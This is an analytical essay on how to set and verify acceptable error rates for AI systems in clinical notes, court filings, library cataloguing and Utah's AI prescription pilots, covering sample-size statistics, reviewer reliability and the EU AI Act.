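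The same error rate can be acceptable for one task but not for another. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong. If a curator asks for 20 exhibition ideas, about one will rest on a historical mistake, which the curator will find when looking it up. If a doctor asks for starting doses for 20 patients, about one patient will get the wrong dose.

The reasoning behind the correctness threshold gives a rough limit on the error rate. If a wrong output does L times as much harm as a right one does good, using the system does more good than harm on average only while its error rate is below 1/(1 + L). If a bad idea wastes ten seconds and a good one is worth a minute, L is one sixth, so the curator gains even if 85% of the ideas are bad. If one wrong dose does as much harm as 9,999 right ones do good, the limit is 0.01%. A hospital may want a stricter limit, because other patients' correct doses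 don't help the patient who gets the wrong one.

### From claims to documents

Developers often measure errors per claim, but a user, such as a doctor reading a summary, reads the whole document. If each claim has an error rate e and errors are independent, a document with n claims is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^n. At 99% accuracy per claim, a 50-claim document is error-free only about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance that the same document has no errors, the error rate has to be about 0.1% per claim.

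The last column of the table shows how many claims someone would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the rate in the first column.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims, all right | 50 claims, all right | Clean claims needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66.5% | 13.0% | 74 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 92.3% | 66.9% | 373 |
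| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

The checker that cut the error rate from 4% to 0.8% raised the chance of an error-free summary from 13% to 67%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99.2% accurate, even though about a third of its summaries still contain an error.

Errors often cluster in a few documents, which leaves more documents error-free than if the errors were independent, but puts more errors in each of the others. In 100 summaries of 50 claims each, 50 independent errors would leave about 60 summaries with no errors. If the same 50 errors came from ten difficult records, with five errors each, 90 summaries would have none. A developer who knows which records are difficult can send only those to a person.

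### How much testing a low rate requires

The figure of about 3,000 claims comes from the same formula. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 claims would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error are good evidence that the rate is below 3/n. A single error in the sample raises the number of claims needed to about 4,700.

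Clinicians in the VeriFact study took about two and a half minutes per claim, so one person working at that speed would need 125 hours to check 3,000 claims. Confirming that wrong doses stay within the 0.01% limit would require checking about 30,000 doses and finding no errors.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers miss a fifth of them, finding no errors in 3,000 claims shows only that the rate is below 0.125%. In the VeriFact study, two clinicians judging the same claim disagreed more than 11% of the time. That much disagreement can easily obscure an error rate of 0.1%, so to demonstrate such a rate, a developer needs clearer definitions and several reviewers for each doubtful claim.

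For very rare and very harmful errors, testing alone is often impractical. A better approach is to make some of these errors impossible. For example, a program can compare every dose with a table of maximum doses and block any dose above the maximum. The developer then has to show that the table and the program are correct, which takes far less work than checking 30,000 doses. Testing can then focus on errors that the table doesn't catch.

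### Clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by the harm they could do. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

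| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Comparing the two published rates directly is misleading because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that set a limit only on false statements would not cover most of the major errors in this study.

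They then combined the likelihood of each error with its possible consequences, which range from a minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. This is a sensible way to set different limits for different errors, but their lowest category of likelihood covers everything below 1%. A service that writes 10,000 notes a month could make errors in 90 of them and still be in that category. A test of 25 notes can't establish a rate that low, since one error in 25 is 4%.

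Demanding accuracy in the prompt did not ensure it. One prompt told GPT-4 that its decisions were "life or death and must be 100% accurate". A later version replaced this with more specific instructions, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies. Major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. Several instructions changed at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. Having the model list the facts before writing the note led to 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions.

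The set-up that did best on omissions produced no major ones in 25 notes, but it produced two major hallucinations. By the formula above, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The researchers also chose their best prompts after comparing results on the transcripts, which came mostly from mock consultations, so errors could well be more common with real patients. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the prompts were for its product, and the version of GPT-4 dates from 2023.

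Most other studies give hospitals even less usable evidence. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, of which two tested their system on data from another institution or population and one analysed the risk to patients.

### Court filings

Courts do not tolerate any invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

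The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). The total grew by about five a day, although some additions may be older rulings. We can't calculate an error rate from the total, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The total leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and includes a few rulings in which AI use was only alleged.

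It is unrealistic to require that a model never invent a citation. If 1% of its citations are invented, an unchecked filing with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented citation. But a lawyer can look up all 30, so it is realistic to require that the filing contain none. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A research tool with a high error rate can still be useful under such a rule if it finds relevant cases and the lawyer reads them.

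The lawyer has to read the cases cited in the filing, because checking only that each case exists would not catch one that has been overruled or that contradicts the point it is cited for.

### Library catalogues

A wrong entry in a library catalogue may keep readers from finding a book, but it rarely injures anyone, and a librarian can correct it later. The difficulty in cataloguing is deciding what counts as an error.

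The Library of Congress tested five machine-learning models on ebooks and compared the results with its own cataloguers' records. The library's *ECD1 Executive Summary* reports that models could usefully extract identifiers, authors and titles, but had difficulty with subject headings, genres and dates. One of the project's research questions, listed in the *Exploring Computational Description Final Presentation*, was what quality benchmarks automated cataloguing should meet.

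These results suggest a separate requirement for each field. An ISBN is either right or wrong, and a program can compare it with the one printed in the book. Subject headings have no single right answer. In *LCSHBench*, Tang (2026) examined 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued. The three libraries shared at least one heading on the same concept for 93.3% of the works, but they often worded it differently.

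Many competent cataloguers would therefore fail a requirement to reproduce one library's exact headings, if it were applied to them as well as to a model. A better requirement might count a subject heading as an error only if a cataloguer would reject it. German librarians rated suggestions this way in the competition on GND headings, though it takes more staff time than an automatic comparison. The second phase of the Library of Congress project accordingly examined which combinations of automation and human work are most effective, according to the Library of Congress' *ECD2 Final Presentation*.

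### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has approved several pilots in which an AI system authorises prescriptions. Officials temporarily waive some state rules, and each company accepts a plan for reviewing the system's decisions that becomes less strict as the system handles more cases.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctor or clinician checks first | Checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
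| Doctronic | Renew 192 listed medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renew some psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | Issue first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | A weekly sample |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's pilot as the first of its kind. The pilot limits harm mainly by restricting what the system can prescribe. The system chooses from a short list of approved skin treatments and can't prescribe anything else, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It offers no oral medicines and excludes severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.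 A disagreement rate below 4% may be acceptable when a poor choice usually means a cream that works badly or irritates the skin, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner.

Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, vitamin E and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The plan in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) counts patients across the whole list, so its first stage of 250 patients covers an average of 1.3 patients for each of the 192 medicines. Some medicines are far more common than others, so many will probably not appear in that stage. A good overall result would therefore provide little evidence about the rarer drugs. Separate limits for high-risk medicines would address this, as would continuing to require a doctor's approval for each medicine until it has enough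 cases of its own.

The agreement's benchmarks include the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but its plan for case reviews sets no figure for it. In Legion's pilot, clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

These figures are less demanding than they look. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, but at 95% confidence its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6%. With ten disagreements in 1,000, the true rate could be as high as 1.7%.

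A high agreement rate may also reflect how easy most cases are. If doctors would approve 98% of renewal requests anyway, a program that approved every request would agree with them 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. Doctronic's agreement addresses this by requiring separate monthly figures for accepted and denied requests.

In a study of 500 online consultations that Doctronic cites in its proposal, its top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. When the AI and clinician disagreed, expert reviewers judged the AI better in 36.1% of cases. The study also found no clinical hallucinations, which for 500 cases means a rate below about 0.6%. Likewise, Nolla's system could handle 500 patients without an error and still have an error rate just under 0.6%.

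Checking a sample of outputs later can show that a system has become much worse, but it often misses rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the system issues 10,000 a month. If doctors review a random 5%, they have only a 40% chance of seeing any of the ten dangerous renewals. Pharmacists and patients can report some of the others, and both can ask for a doctor's review.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor. They also said that reviewers grade each disagreement by its risk, and that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to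 the next stage. This is a good defence of the first stage, but it leaves open what evidence would justify the second, when patients receive the medicine before a doctor has reviewed the decision.

### Is it enough to match people?

People make mistakes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by humans. This leads to a common argument for accepting AI systems:

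1. Society already accepts people's error rate on the task.
2. The system makes errors no more often than people do.
3. Rejecting the system would therefore not reduce errors, and it would lose any savings in time or cost.
4. So the system is acceptable.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection from a machine but not from a doctor. It is even stronger where the alternative is no care. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so some patients whose renewals an AI refuses may go without their medicine.

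But the third step doesn't follow from the second, because two equal error rates can lead to different amounts of harm. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), reviewers rated doctors' notes higher than model-generated ones for both correctness (4.90 out of 5, against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). Newer models may do better, but a hospital would still have to compare them with its own staff on each kind of serious error.

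Mistakes by a single model can also repeat across many cases. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new guideline. About ten will misread it, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If all 1,000 instead rely on one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them get it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but a health system can cope with ten far more easily than with 1,000. Different models share some errors, so using several helps less than one might hope. For example, the same 104 invented package names appeared in the outputs of all five models.

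Repetition also has an advantage, because once someone finds the error, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with 1,000 doctors. Whether this advantage outweighs the risk depends on how quickly people discover errors. People would probably notice within days if a program gave the wrong dose for every patient on a common drug, but it might take them years to notice that it overlooks a rare interaction between two drugs.

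Responsibility is a separate condition, because a low error rate doesn't determine who compensates harmed patients. In *Mata*, the court fined the lawyers and their firm, not the maker of ChatGPT. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. For prescriptions, Drug Topics (2026) reports that one of Doctronic's doctors will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and that the company has accepted liability for itself and its doctors. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not yet worked out whether such a company is responsible in the way a doctor is.

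A contract or an insurance policy can largely take care of compensation for errors, so compensation is little reason to reject a more accurate system. But being responsible for errors also gives someone a reason to look for them, and a doctor whose name is on thousands of prescriptions he or she never saw has little opportunity to do so.

### How well people catch errors

The comparison with people also has to include the reviewer, because the errors that reach a patient or client are those the writer makes and the reviewer misses. If human writers make errors in 1% of claims and reviewers catch 80% of them, 0.2% of claims are still wrong after review. If a model makes errors in 0.5% of claims but writes so convincingly that reviewers catch only half, 0.25% are still wrong. The final documents then contain slightly more errors, even though the model made half as many as the human writers.

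In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) call a broader version of this problem the accuracy paradox. They argue that the more authoritative a system appears, the more readily people rely on it without checking. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much checking declines. If a model's error rate halves, readers are worse off only if the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles, which can't happen if reviewers already miss more than half.

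The evidence on reviewers is discouraging, though little of it comes from routine work. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people misjudged more than 40% of answers even before any preference tuning, and clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about which statements the records failed to support.

Some errors are hard to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong. About 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. A note that reads "no chest pain" is plausible even if the patient reported chest pain, and only a reader who remembers the conversation or opens the transcript will notice the error. The invented cases in *Mata* had case names, quotations and internal citations, like real ones.

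Review is also expensive, and many studies don't establish how reliable it is. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, reviewed methods for evaluating medical summaries. They found that researchers often design a scoring system for one project, often use a single evaluator, and don't always report whether evaluators agree. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

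Automation bias could affect Utah's figures. If doctors see the AI's decision before making their own, some of the agreement may be deference. A fairer test would have doctors decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's decisions.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes in the outputs they check, then removing any that remain before the outputs reach patients. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their catch rate is about 80%. The organisation can multiply the share they miss by the model's error rate to estimate the error rate after review. The planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones, since reviewers will catch an absurd dose more often than a missing "not".

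Giving reviewers less to check can also help. A lawyer confirming 30 citations against a database has a clear task with a definite end, while a doctor asked to "review" a fluent two-page summary does not and may only read it for plausibility. Showing the source passage beside each claim, as Asgari and colleagues did for their reviewers, makes the doctor's task more like the lawyer's.

### What the law requires

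Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their use, but it sets no numerical threshold. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used in the accompanying instructions. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

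Other articles come closer to setting a reliability requirement. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. The provider therefore chooses the figure but must be able to defend it. If users rely on whole documents, a provider that reports only accuracy per claim gives them a poor basis for judging the system, even if the figure is correct.

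These duties cover only the uses and products that the Act classes as high-risk. For example, software that helps a judge research the law is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the same software in a lawyer's office is not. The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

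The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires personal data to be accurate, whatever the risk class of the system. Li and colleagues describe a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and got a made-up story that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb has used the accuracy principle to challenge the companies behind such models. The principle covers only information about identifiable people, so it would apply to that story but not to a false statement about a drug's usual dose.

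The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15. Li and colleagues describe a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sector-specific rules that is more flexible but leaves gaps. Court rules place the duty on whoever files the document, while Utah's pilots set it out in individual agreements with companies. These agreements can waive state rules but not federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot therefore raises the question of whether its app is a medical device that needs federal review, in which case state approval would not be enough.
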